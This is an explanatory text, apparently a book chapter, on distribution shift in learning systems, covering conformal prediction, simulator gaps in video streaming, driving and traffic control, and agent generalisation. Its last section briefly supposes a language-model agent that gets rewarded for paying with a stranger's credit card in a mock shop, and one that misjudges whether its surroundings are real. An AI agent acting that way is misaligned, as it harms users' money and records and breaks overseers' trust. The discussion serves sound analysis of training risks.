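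Weighted conformal prediction extends conformal prediction to covariate shift. It gives the error on each held-out example the same weight used earlier to correct a model's training. It also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite, which guards against overconfidence when data is scarce.

Suppose that 1% of 1,000 held-back readings are busy, while 90% of readings in use will be. Each busy reading has a weight of 90, and each quiet one about 0.1. For a new busy case, the total weight is about 1,090, of which the case itself takes 90, or 8.3%. A 90% interval is therefore finite, but if errors are larger in busy periods, it has to extend to the largest of the ten busy errors. A 95% interval is unlimited. If none of the held-back readings were busy, the weight of a busy case would be infinite, and the only valid interval would include every possible outcome.

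That answer doesn't overstate confidence, but it is little use to the operator. The method requires correct weights and overlap between the held-back data and the conditions of use. If the operator underestimates how common busy periods will be, the intervals can be too narrow. Under concept shift, the guarantee fails even with perfect weights. The guarantee is also only an average over all situations, so if peaks make up a tenth of the time, 90% intervals could contain the true value in every quiet hour and miss it at every peak.

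Taufiq uses conformal prediction and an old policy's log to produce an interval for the outcome under a new policy. The interval varies with the situation, so a doctor could see the range of likely results for a particular patient instead of an average over all patients. But if the log never includes the new treatment for such patients, the method cannot estimate the weights it needs to adjust the old data to the new policy.

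### Stress tests without peak data

An operator without peak data may still know something about the peak. The engineers on the cooling project tested their networks against expected responses to changed settings, and the operator can do the same with load, though such tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to look for. Waiting times must rise steeply as a server nears capacity. At load 0.99, the straight line predicts a wait of 3.2 minutes and the queue formula gives 100, so an engineer could reject the line without any readings from busy periods.

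The operator can also split the quiet data by load instead of at random. A line through the readings at 0.2 and 0.35 predicts 1.83 minutes at 0.5, where the true figure is 2.0. With standard errors of 0.02 minutes per reading, that error is about 3.5 times what chance would normally produce. The line fails this test, though it might have passed one that used a random split across the same loads. The 0.17-minute error gives little idea of the 7-minute error at load 0.9, but it shows that the model's confidence is unjustified even slightly beyond its data.

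If the operator can get a few results from the peak, checking the model's confidence takes far fewer of them than learning a policy does. A test could use ten independent peak predictions, each made with 90% confidence. If the model is right 90% of the time, it will get six or fewer right in only about 1% of such tests. If it is right half the time, it will do so in 83% of them.

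## Gaps between simulators and live conditions

An operator who cannot test at peak hours can build a simulator and generate as many busy evenings as the agent needs. The agent can then try anything, including settings that would cut off real customers. But a simulator still restricts where the agent explores, because the agent experiences only what the designers built in. The resulting loss of performance in the real environment is called the sim-to-real gap.

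One cause of these gaps is wrong dynamics, where an action leads to different results in the simulator than in reality. A simulator that used the straight line from the queue example would greatly underestimate waits at heavy load. The other cause is a narrow range of conditions. A simulator that uses the correct queue formula but never generates a load above 0.5 reproduces the quiet hours accurately but omits the busy evenings. Wrong dynamics are a form of concept shift, while a narrow range produces covariate shift or missing support. The first requires a corrected formula and the second requires more varied loads, and neither repair fixes the other fault. Simulators for traffic signals and for language-model agents can have both faults.

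### How an optimiser exploits simulator errors

As with estimates from logs, a program that searches for the highest simulated score tends to pick policies that the simulator overrates. Let J(π) be the reward that policy π would earn in reality and Ĵ(π) its score in the simulator. Let π* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the one with the highest simulated score. Even if the simulator's errors average zero for every policy,

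E[Ĵ(π̂)] ≥ E[Ĵ(π*)] = J(π*) ≥ E[J(π̂)]

where the averages are over the errors that the designers might have made. The chosen policy's simulated score is therefore at least as high, on average, as its real one.

Suppose that 100 policies have real values with a standard deviation of 1, and that the simulator's errors are independent and just as large. The policy that scores highest in the simulator averages 3.5 there but only 1.8 in reality, while the best of the 100 is really worth 2.5 on average. With 10,000 policies, the top scorer averages 5.4 in the simulator and 2.7 in reality. Searching more policies therefore finds a better one but overstates its value by more. Running the simulator for longer does not reduce the overstatement, because the error for a given policy is the same every time.

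Video streaming shows how this can happen. A streaming service cuts its video into chunks of about two seconds and stores each chunk in several sizes. Larger chunks look better but take longer to arrive, and playback stalls if the viewer's buffer of downloaded video runs out before the next chunk arrives. An adaptive bitrate algorithm picks which size of each chunk to send. Engineers often test these algorithms by replaying download speeds from past sessions, which assumes that the speed does not depend on the size picked.

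Suppose a connection takes 0.2 seconds to start and then delivers 5 megabits a second. A 5-megabit chunk takes 1.2 seconds, so its measured speed is 4.2 megabits a second. A 1-megabit chunk takes 0.4 seconds, so its measured speed is 2.5. If the log comes from an algorithm that always sent large chunks, a simulator that replays the logged speed calculates that a small chunk will arrive in 0.24 seconds. An agent trained in this simulator can learn to send large chunks until the buffer holds only 0.3 seconds of video, and then switch to a small one. Playback never stalls in the simulator, but on the real connection it stalls for 0.1 seconds each time.

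### The Puffer trial

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) compared streaming algorithms on Puffer, a public live-television website they ran at Stanford University. Between January 2019 and February 2020, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The site randomly assigned each session to an algorithm, and users did not know which one. The main comparison took about eight months and covered 637,189 streams, totaling 13.1 years of video.

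| Algorithm | How it chooses a chunk | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | By how full the buffer is | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead from recent download speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Plans ahead with more cautious predictions | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Plans ahead with a neural network trained on live data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

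BBA is a simple, older rule that newer algorithms had often beaten in published tests. On Puffer, Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its pictures resembled the originals less closely. In an emulator, which runs the real software over an artificial connection, Pensieve had stalled the least of all the algorithms at broadband speeds recorded by the FCC. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve, which aims for a high bitrate rather than a close resemblance to the original and receives less information about upcoming chunks.

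Network behaviour is heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Only 4% of the streams stalled. Connections slower than 6 megabits a second made up 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. A collection of recorded speeds can therefore resemble the network in most respects and still omit the cases that determine which algorithm is better.

Heavy tails also make it hard to learn from live trials. Yan and colleagues estimated that reliably distinguishing two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of video, which was about twelve days of the site's entire traffic at the time. A reinforcement learning agent has to detect the effects of many small changes in its behaviour, so it would improve extremely slowly on live streams.

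The researchers retrained Pensieve on network speeds recorded on Puffer itself to test whether a narrow range of conditions was to blame. It improved, but it was still significantly worse than BBA in a month-long trial. More representative speeds were therefore not enough, and the remaining shortfall could come from inaccurate dynamics in the simulator or from Pensieve's design.

Fugu uses a neural network only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. A conventional planning program then uses the predictions to choose the chunk. Each delivery shows within seconds how accurate the prediction was, so the network gets far more feedback than an agent that has to wait for rare stalls. The network also learned from chunks sent by every algorithm on the site, which exposed it to choices that Fugu itself might not have made. Fugu's streams stalled about a third less than BBA's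 and had better picture quality.

The clearest evidence of a sim-to-real gap is that a version of Fugu trained in the emulator did far worse on the live site than the version trained on live data, and worse than every other algorithm. But live data alone weren't enough. Fugu stalled 2.5 times as much when the researchers replaced its neural network with a linear model, and five times as much when the network gave a single best guess instead of a range of probabilities. Yan and colleagues caution that a predictor trained on Puffer might not work elsewhere, because Puffer was a single university server with viewers across the United States.

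### Later results on the same platform

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) examined the error in replayed speeds. Puffer assigns algorithms at random, so the underlying connections should be equally good for every algorithm's users. But the recorded speeds differed between algorithms, because the choice of chunks affects the speed. CausalSim uses the random assignment to separate the state of the connection from the effect of the algorithm's choices. It then predicts how a new algorithm would have performed on the same connection.

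The researchers used CausalSim to tune an existing algorithm, BOLA1. An ordinary replay predicted that the tuned version would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA. On the live site, it stalled 0.7 times as much, with similar picture quality. The replay was too pessimistic, whereas an optimiser exploits errors that are too optimistic. An engineer who trusted the replay would have discarded a good algorithm and never collected the data that could correct the mistake, as in the hot stove effect.

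CausalSim still mispredicted stall rates by up to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the ordinary replay. It also needs data from a randomised trial and assumes that an algorithm's choices do not change the underlying connection.

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day on data from the previous two weeks, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well. Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) addressed the narrow range of conditions in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, and followed the comparison for almost 900 days. On average, daily retraining reduced stalls by only about 4% compared with a version that was never retrained, and the effect fluctuated widely. They attribute this to the random choice of training samples, most of which came from ordinary sessions. Doubling the number of samples made almost no difference.

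Memento estimates how many similar samples it already has and discards mainly from the most crowded groups, so rare cases stay in its memory. In nine months on Puffer, it stalled 14% less than the version without retraining, while picture quality fell by 0.13%. It retrained only seven times in that period. Keeping the samples with the largest prediction errors worked less well. The model improved on rare cases but got worse on ordinary ones, and some large errors were only noise.

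Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, showed that an agent trained in a simulator can beat BBA on the live site after all. They trained a reinforcement learning agent, Gelato, on 40,000 recorded sessions from Puffer. Fewer than 6.5% of the sessions they collected had an average speed too low for the highest-quality video, so an agent that trains on randomly chosen sessions rarely has a difficult decision to make. Their method, Plume, groups similar sessions and gives each group a weight of

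1 / (the group's share of all sessions)

If 5% of sessions are slow and the rest are fast, the agent then trains on equal numbers of both.

Between October 2022 and October 2023, Gelato stalled 81% less than BBA, 78% less than a version of Fugu from February 2019 and 75% less than the algorithm tuned with CausalSim. It also had better picture quality than all three. The trial covered 58.9 years of video across the algorithms.

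Patel and colleagues also ran a version of Gelato trained on randomly chosen sessions. It stalled 45% less than the CausalSim algorithm, which implies that balancing the sessions removed about 55% of the remaining stalls. The two versions had the same design and simulator, so the difference is good evidence that rare conditions matter. But the version with random sampling was already much better than BBA, so training in a simulator does not inevitably lead to a failure like Pensieve's. Gelato has a different neural network from Pensieve, optimises picture quality directly and keeps a longer record of recent stalls. Its simulator replayed recorded speeds, a practice that Alomar and colleagues criticise, so a simulator with somewhat wrong dynamics can evidently still produce a good policy.

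### Rare events in automated driving

On Puffer, 4% of streams contained a stall. Dangerous moments on the road are much rarer. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that ordinary driving data contain so little information about dangerous moments that a neural network learns little about safety even from a large dataset.

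They give a mathematical account of this in a 2022 preprint of the article. A neural network learns by averaging many small suggested corrections, one from each training example. Suppose that corrections from ordinary driving average zero, so that only the critical moments, a share ρ of the data, show how to become safer. The ordinary moments still add noise. If their corrections are typically as large as those from critical moments, Liu and Feng prove that

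variance using all moments ≥ (variance using critical moments only) / ρ

If one moment in a million is critical, the program needs at least a million times as much data to get an equally precise average, unless it filters out the ordinary moments. The assumption about the size of the corrections is probably most plausible early in training, when the network's responses are still largely random.

Filtering requires a good definition of "critical". The definition must include near misses as well as crashes, because the car also has to learn from the actions that prevented a crash. It must also exclude any seconds before a crash that were not yet dangerous, since the danger may have begun only when another driver swerved.

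Restricting data collection makes rare events even rarer in the data. In *TRAVERSE* (2024), Thalapanane, Senthil Kumar and colleagues note that researchers usually collect driving data in safe, normal conditions, which leaves cars trained on it poorly prepared for accidents. They built a virtual-reality simulator in which people drive through eight dangerous situations, including a deer on the road and a car running a red light. Participants rated it more realistic than an earlier simulator, but their ratings do not show whether a car trained on such data would drive more safely.

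Dense reinforcement learning concentrates training on critical moments. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a version that learns which situations are likely to make a test car crash.

1. The program uses existing models to estimate the risk of a crash in each state. A state is critical if this estimate is above zero.
2. It starts each training run in a randomly chosen critical state.
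3. It removes uncritical states from the record of the run and joins up the critical ones.
4. It passes information about crashes back along the shortened record with Bellman updates.

An hour of driving with ten decisions a second has 36,000 steps. If the only critical moment is a three-second near miss, cutting everything else leaves 30. Training the traffic around a test car on records shortened this way has made safety evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. To estimate the actual crash rate, engineers must weight the results, because the tests contain far more danger than ordinary roads do.

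Similar data can improve the car itself. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that training on crashes together with real and simulated near misses improved the safety of automated driving by up to 90%. That is the best result, not the average, but it suggests that much of the shortfall in safety comes from gaps in the training data. The method still depends on the models that identify critical states, because the program deletes any dangerous situation to which they assign zero risk.

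### Domain randomisation

Engineers rarely know the exact friction of a floor or the capacity of a connection. The main remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws these quantities at random for each training run. If ξ stands for the unknown quantities, the program looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all the draws:

max over π of E_ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

The randomised range must include the values the agent will meet in use, in the combinations in which they occur. A simulator that varies load and equipment failures separately may never produce a failure at peak load. Randomisation also cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If a streaming simulator treats download speed as independent of chunk size, drawing many different speeds does not make speed depend on chunk size.

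A wide range has a drawback, as a simple example shows. An agent must choose a fixed sending rate without knowing the connection's capacity. It earns one point per unit sent if the rate is within capacity and loses 10 points otherwise. The true capacity is 10, and the simulator draws capacities uniformly from a range.

| Range in the simulator | Best rate in training | Reward in reality |
|---|---|---|
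| 11 to 13 | 11 | −10 |
| 9 to 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 to 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 to 18 | 4 | 4 |

The agent trained on the range from 11 to 13 overloads the real connection every time. Training on a range that contains the true capacity prevents this, but the agent trained on the widest range leaves 60% of the capacity unused. It is cautious because it has to use the same rate for every connection. If it could measure the capacity first, it would send 10 units after training on any of the last three ranges. Gelato's record of recent stalls similarly helps the agent notice and respond to a poor connection. Measuring takes time, though, and a test that overloads a busy network is the kind of experiment the operator wanted to avoid.

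Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Genet*, found problems with training on both narrow and wide ranges of network conditions. They trained an agent to control how fast a computer sends data, using artificial connections with parameters from an earlier study. The agent beat BBR, a widely used hand-written rule, on new connections from the same range but did much worse than BBR on recordings of real ones. Agents trained on recordings of mobile connections also did poorly on wired ones, and vice versa.

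When the researchers widened the range, the agents' advantage over hand-written rules shrank, even in tests drawn from the wider range. The agents were still better on average but lost to the rules in a substantial share of cases. Caution may be part of the reason. Xia and colleagues suggest another, which is that each training step uses only 20 to 50 connections, and when these vary greatly, successive steps can push the policy in different directions.

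Genet searches for simulated conditions in which the agent does much worse than a hand-written rule and adds them to the training. The rule's success shows that a better result is possible there, so the agent probably has something to learn. Compared with random sampling, Genet improved performance by 8% to 25% in video streaming, 14% to 24% in controlling sending rates and 15% in distributing jobs among servers. It ignores conditions in which the rule also does badly, even if a better policy exists. It also searches only within the range that the engineers specify, so an agent trained for connections of up to 100 megabits a second gets no practice at 1,000.

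### The size of the gap now

The gap between simulators and live conditions depends on the task, the simulator and the policy. A race car that Wendl and colleagues tested in 2026 roughly doubled its reward by practising on the real track. Its simulator-trained starting policy may have been cautious by design, so the simulator's errors may not account for the whole difference.

An operator can estimate a simulator's errors by comparing its predictions with results that are already available. Alomar and colleagues set aside all of BBA's sessions and predicted how full its users' buffers would be by replaying sessions from another algorithm, BOLA2. The ordinary replay's predictions were closer to BOLA2's results than to BBA's, which showed without a new live trial that the replay had the dynamics wrong. A network operator could run the same test on two configurations that have both run in the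 evening. The test is less informative about a policy that differs greatly from both, and a long search in the simulator is likely to produce such a policy.

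## How far learning carries over to unexplored conditions

Contrary to premise 3, an agent sometimes fills the gaps in its experience correctly, even without a formula like the one for the queue. For example, a traffic-signal controller that has learned to clear a long line of cars from the east may do the same for a line from the west. Success depends partly on whether the agent could have encountered the new situation during training.

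### Reachable and unreachable conditions

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a state reachable if the agent could have got there from one of its starting points in training, and unreachable otherwise. For example, a robot that always starts in the hall of one house can reach the kitchen of that house, even if it never goes there, but it cannot reach another house.

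The conditions an agent can reach depend on the actions it is allowed to take. Suppose a traffic signal controller learns at night, when two cars a minute arrive from the east. It could build up a queue of 30 cars by holding their light red for 15 minutes, but it has no way to reproduce the evening's higher arrival rate, because its actions don't bring more cars to the junction. If the operator forbids such long red lights, the controller can't reach the long queue either.

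Wider exploration helps with reachable states because any state that can follow a reachable state is itself reachable. An agent that knows the best action in every reachable state will therefore act perfectly from any of them, even one it has never started from. An agent that has practised only the best route from the hall to the front door may not know how to get there from the kitchen.

A policy can be right in every reachable state and arbitrarily bad in unreachable ones, as Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues point out in *Explore-Go* (2024). Wider exploration can help in unreachable states only indirectly, by changing what the agent's neural network learns from the states the agent visits.

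### Forty starting points in four rooms

The 2023 study tested both cases in a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. It trained from 40 fixed starting states, which differed in the positions of the agent, the goal and the doorways.

The researchers varied how long the agent kept exploring. It began by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves fell steadily to 1%. This took 50,000 steps in the shortest schedule, where about 6% of all moves were random, and all 500,000 steps of training in the longest, where about 50% were. The agent kept all its experience in memory, so it could keep learning from early random moves.

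The researchers then tested the agent from two sets of 40 new starting states. For the reachable set, they changed only the agent's position and direction. For the unreachable set, they also rearranged the doorways, which the agent cannot do. Across 100 repetitions, longer exploration improved the results on both sets but hardly changed the score from the original starting states, so an operator who looked only at training results would have missed the benefit.

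To find out where the benefit came from, Weltevrede and colleagues froze the early layers of the trained networks and retrained the later ones on a narrow set of data, mostly from the best routes. The networks that had learned from longer exploration still did better on both test sets. This suggests that longer exploration had improved how the early layers represented the rooms.

### How extra states break a false association

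The 2024 paper uses a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre to explain the benefit for unreachable states. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts at the end of a different arm, against a different background colour. Each colour goes with one direction on the shortest routes, so the agent can score perfectly in training by looking at the colour and ignoring its position, but it can't use that rule when the background is white.

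Four colours and four directions make 16 combinations, but the shortest routes include only four of them. If the agent wanders into the other arms before heading for the goal, it can encounter all 16. Colour then no longer predicts the correct direction, and the network has to use position, which also works on a white background.

Explore-Go, the method the paper is named after, produces this wandering on purpose. At the start of each training run, a separate policy explores for a random number of steps and ignores the rewards. The agent takes over where that policy stops and learns only from what follows. In 100 repetitions on the cross, a standard agent mastered the four training tasks but did not reliably solve the white tasks. The Explore-Go agent learned more slowly but reached a similar training score and did significantly better on the white tasks.

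Exploration helps the agent discover that colour doesn't affect the right choice here. Load does affect it, so an agent that tried every setting of a cooling plant on mild nights might learn to ignore the date, but it would still have no evidence that two chillers use less power than one when the load is 800 tons.

### Where wider exploration helped less

Weltevrede and colleagues also tried Explore-Go on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 100 levels drawn at random from the game's full range. In 11 games, Explore-Go made no clear difference. It may have helped in Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot and slightly hurt performance in Chaser and Ninja, but the researchers trained only five agents of each kind per game.

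In the three games where the exploring policy seemed to help, other objects move on their own, so the scene changes even if the player hardly moves. In many of the other games, the policy probably failed to find new situations. The steps it used also left the main agent with less practice.

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) repeated the four-room experiment with 200 training tasks and 200 unreachable test tasks. Adding random moves to the training data slightly improved test results but made the agent's estimates of future reward less accurate. Random moves often lead to states where the agent has not tried the action it would choose next, which causes the same extrapolation error as in offline learning.

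More exploration can give worse results. TEE, an existing method that keeps exploring throughout training, tried more combinations of states and actions than Explore-Go but did worse on the test tasks and had larger errors in its estimates. Explore-Go leaves the exploratory moves out of the training data and lets the agent continue from each new state, so the agent sees the results of its own choices. When the researchers put the exploratory moves back, the errors grew and the test results got worse. They caution that their experiments do not fully separate the effect of covering more states from that of accurate estimates.

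Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze, where the agent trained with four possible goal positions and was then tested with 14. In two simulated robot tasks, it helped at most slightly when the agent received the robot's position as numbers, but it clearly helped in one task when the agent received images. This may be because images contain more irrelevant detail that an agent can mistake for a cue, but the image experiments also used more training tasks and a different algorithm.

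In all these experiments, training and test tasks came from the same range of possibilities, so even the unreachable test tasks resembled the training tasks. A peak load higher than any in the training data is a harder test.

A later paper proves a guarantee for problems with a known kind of symmetry. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, study networks that learn to copy a trained agent's choices. They assume that some transformation, such as rotating the whole scene, leaves the right action unchanged. Their limit on the loss of performance then depends on the gap between the transformations in the training data and those in use. For a rotation by an angle θ, the gap is

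2 sin(θ / 2)

Suppose a robot arm has practised from four positions spaced 90° apart around a target. Any new position around the target is then at most 45° from a familiar one, and the gap is at most 0.77. With eight evenly spaced positions, the gap is at most 0.39. The proof concerns the average of infinitely many networks of infinite width, but in experiments, ordinary ensembles that copied the agent's choices in varied states also did better than the original agent. A rise in load is not a symmetry of this kind if it changes which action is best.

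### Traffic signals under unfamiliar demand

Traffic-signal experiments are closer to the network operator's problem because demand changes between training and use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained two controllers for a simulated four-way junction. Each controller received the number of vehicles in every lane and chose which traffic streams got a green light. The researchers compared them with actuated control, a common method that uses detectors and fixed rules to lengthen or end a green light. They tuned the actuated control separately for each test, which made it harder to beat.

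A demand pattern sets how many cars travel between each pair of roads. One controller trained only on pattern A, and another trained on patterns A, B and C. When tested on A, both reduced average delay by about 11% to 32% compared with actuated control, depending on the stream of traffic. Adding B and C to the training therefore barely affected performance on A.

The researchers then tested both controllers on three new patterns, using a measure of difference that is 0 for identical patterns and higher for less similar ones.

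| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from the nearest of A, B and C | Controller trained on A | Controller trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Better than actuated control on most streams | About the same |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Uneven results | Much better on several busy streams |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Worse than actuated control on eastbound traffic | Better than actuated control on most streams |

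Even the second controller did slightly worse than actuated control on two left turns in pattern D. Each turn carried only 60 cars an hour, so delays there had little effect on the controller's reward, which depended on total delay.

Adding patterns B and C made the training data more varied, but it also brought the data closer to D and F. It hardly changed the distance to E, where the two controllers did about equally well. Closeness could therefore explain much of the second controller's advantage. To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers would have to add patterns that are as far from D as A is.

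Kwesiga and colleagues also kept total demand between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. Their results are good evidence of how well learning carries over when cars change where they are going, but weaker evidence of how well it carries over from an almost empty road to an overloaded one.

### From busy days to quiet ones

In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) trained a controller on weekday traffic and tested it on weekend traffic. The simulation reproduced a junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road and used real hourly traffic counts. The controller set each green light to last between 15 and 60 seconds, and it stopped learning after training. Delay was measured as the average time a vehicle stood still.

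| Test traffic | Learned controller (seconds) | Actuated control (seconds) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday | 27.2 | 41.5 | 34% |
| Weekday with 15% less traffic | 26.3 | 35.8 | 26% |
| Weekday with 15% more traffic | 29.4 | 46.8 | 37% |
| Friday | 25.9 | 34.7 | 25% |
| Saturday | 26.6 | 40.2 | 34% |

Compared with fixed timings, the controller reduced delay by 42% on Friday and 45% on Saturday. Its advantage over actuated control was smaller on Friday, probably because lighter traffic left less delay to remove, since the advantage shrank by a similar amount on a weekday with 15% less traffic. However, Alsaqabi did not train a controller on weekend traffic, so the effect of leaving weekends out of training is unknown.

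Transfer from busy to quiet traffic is easier than the reverse. Each training run covered 24 hours, in which traffic rose from a quiet night to the rush hour and fell again. The controller had therefore practised at most of the loads that a quieter weekend produces, whereas a controller trained only at night would have had no practice at rush-hour loads. The controller kept its advantage when tested in the harder direction, with 15% more traffic, but that increase is small compared with the difference between night and rush hour.

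Training only on peak traffic can also fail to prepare controllers for quieter traffic. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes controllers trained on peak-hour traffic in which a fixed share of cars turned at each junction. These controllers performed worse than simple rules in off-peak traffic. Controllers trained with randomly varied shares, a form of domain randomisation, performed much better.

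### From ordinary traffic to a surge

In an older study, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) tested how a controller trained on ordinary traffic handles a surge. They simulated a junction over four hours of a weekday morning, based on real demand, and multiplied the traffic from the north by 2.5 for two hours to imitate the end of a concert or match. The controller trained only on ordinary mornings did significantly worse in the surge than one trained on surges. It was also erratic, with extremely long travel times in some runs.

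The ordinary training was still useful. When the researchers trained a controller on 40 ordinary mornings and then let it keep learning on mornings with a surge, it took only a couple of surge mornings to match a controller that had trained on surges from the start. The controller's mistakes while it adapts matter little in a simulator, but at a real junction drivers would bear the consequences.

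Even with the right training, the controller's advantage was smaller in a surge. Average travel time was 4% lower than under actuated control (306 seconds compared with 320), whereas on ordinary mornings it was 33% lower (200 seconds compared with 299). As with the cooling agent, a smaller advantage at the peak therefore does not by itself show that the training was too narrow.

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) simulated nine junctions in central Athens, estimated which mixtures of traffic demand their controllers handled worst, and trained the controllers further on those mixtures. Queues shortened in all eight test scenarios, by up to 51%, and also on a road network not used in training.

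### Variety and amount of data

An agent that explores more may also collect more data, so a better result does not prove that variety was the cause. In the Athens experiment, the improved controllers had both extra training and different demand, so their effects cannot be separated. Rodrigues and Azevedo show that experience with surges helps agents during surges. Because that experience covers the test condition, their comparison does not measure the benefit of variety in general.

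Kwesiga and colleagues' experiment controls better for the amount of training data. Training continued to 5,000 simulated hours, but the controller trained only on pattern A stopped improving noticeably after about 500. A shortage of data from pattern A is therefore unlikely to explain its poor results on pattern D.

In the Explore-Go experiments, exploratory steps counted towards the total, so both agents had the same number of interactions with the environment. The Explore-Go agent learned from less data because it discarded those steps. Extra data therefore cannot explain the cases where it did better, such as the four rooms.

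The 2023 study most clearly isolates the effect of the exploration schedule, because every agent in its main comparison took 500,000 steps and only the schedule differed. The researchers also trained the agent with the longest schedule for another 500,000 steps after its exploration had ended. Its test results got worse because a growing share of its data came from routes it had already learned. When the agent instead sampled evenly from the distinct state-action pairs in its memory, its results kept improving.

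An operator who can explore only at night may gain more from trying varied traffic patterns and settings than from repeating the same test on more nights. The variety could help the agent handle unfamiliar combinations of night-time conditions, but it would provide no direct evidence about peak loads.

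## Language-model agents trained in simulated environments

Developers of language-model agents restrict exploration for the same reason as the network operator. An agent that learned to shop, edit files and send messages by trial and error on real accounts would make harmful mistakes, so developers let it practise in mock websites, text games and code sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). It then works on real systems, where it can spend people's money and delete their records. Besides the usual sim-to-real gap, this training carries a risk that doesn't arise with a cooling plant's controller, because the agent can reason about whether its surroundings are real and reach the wrong conclusion.

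### How the training works

Developers start with a model that can already read and write, and give it a task, such as finding a particular kind of shoe in an online shop. The model writes its reasoning and an action, the environment returns the result as text, and this repeats until the task ends or the model runs out of turns. A program then scores the attempt, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

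In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times. Attempt i, with score Rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in other attempts less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the agent paid with a stranger's credit card in one of the two successes, that attempt gets the same 1.73 as the honest one, unless the designers thought to penalize this. Nobody loses money in a mock shop, so the training data doesn't include the harm that makes the action wrong.

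Each training environment must score the model's attempts and let it try the same task many times. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that such environments are expensive to build, and sometimes impossible for a company's private systems. Developers therefore train agents in only a few environments before deploying them in many.

### Transfer between environments

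Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how much training an agent in one environment helps it in others. They used a mock shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's scores, out of 100, after training in one environment at a time.

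| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

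Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the practised environment, but by only 3.44 points in the others. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained an average of 3.32 points in the other environments. Some skills carried over. SearchQA training taught the model to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box, which also helped in the shopping environment.

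Training on BabyAI cut one model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and got worse at planning without it. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised a smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. Repeating the training with the list removed from BabyAI would test their explanation.

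Restricting practice to easy tasks within one environment hurt performance much less. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on the hard tasks. Across the five environments, the agent trained on easy tasks scored 2 to 10 points lower on hard tasks than the agent trained on hard ones. The hard tasks had the same rules and kinds of action, so most of what the agent had learned still applied.

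Liu and colleagues found larger losses with a different, 8-billion-parameter model. Training in WebShop cut its success rate in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%. With the same pair of environments, Xi and colleagues' 7B model lost about 2 points and their 3B model gained about 10. Transfer evidently depends on the model and the training method as well as on the environments.

Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved performance in other environments better than training on ALFWorld's realistic household tasks, so more realistic environments were not necessarily better for training. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments are more useful when they make the agent read a lot of information and plan many steps ahead. They had only four environments to compare, so they tested part of this idea by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the training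 tasks. After WebShop training, the success rate in ALFWorld was 17.8% with the added details and 10.8% without them, compared with 25.8% before training. The details raised combined success in unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, although success in Sokoban sometimes fell.

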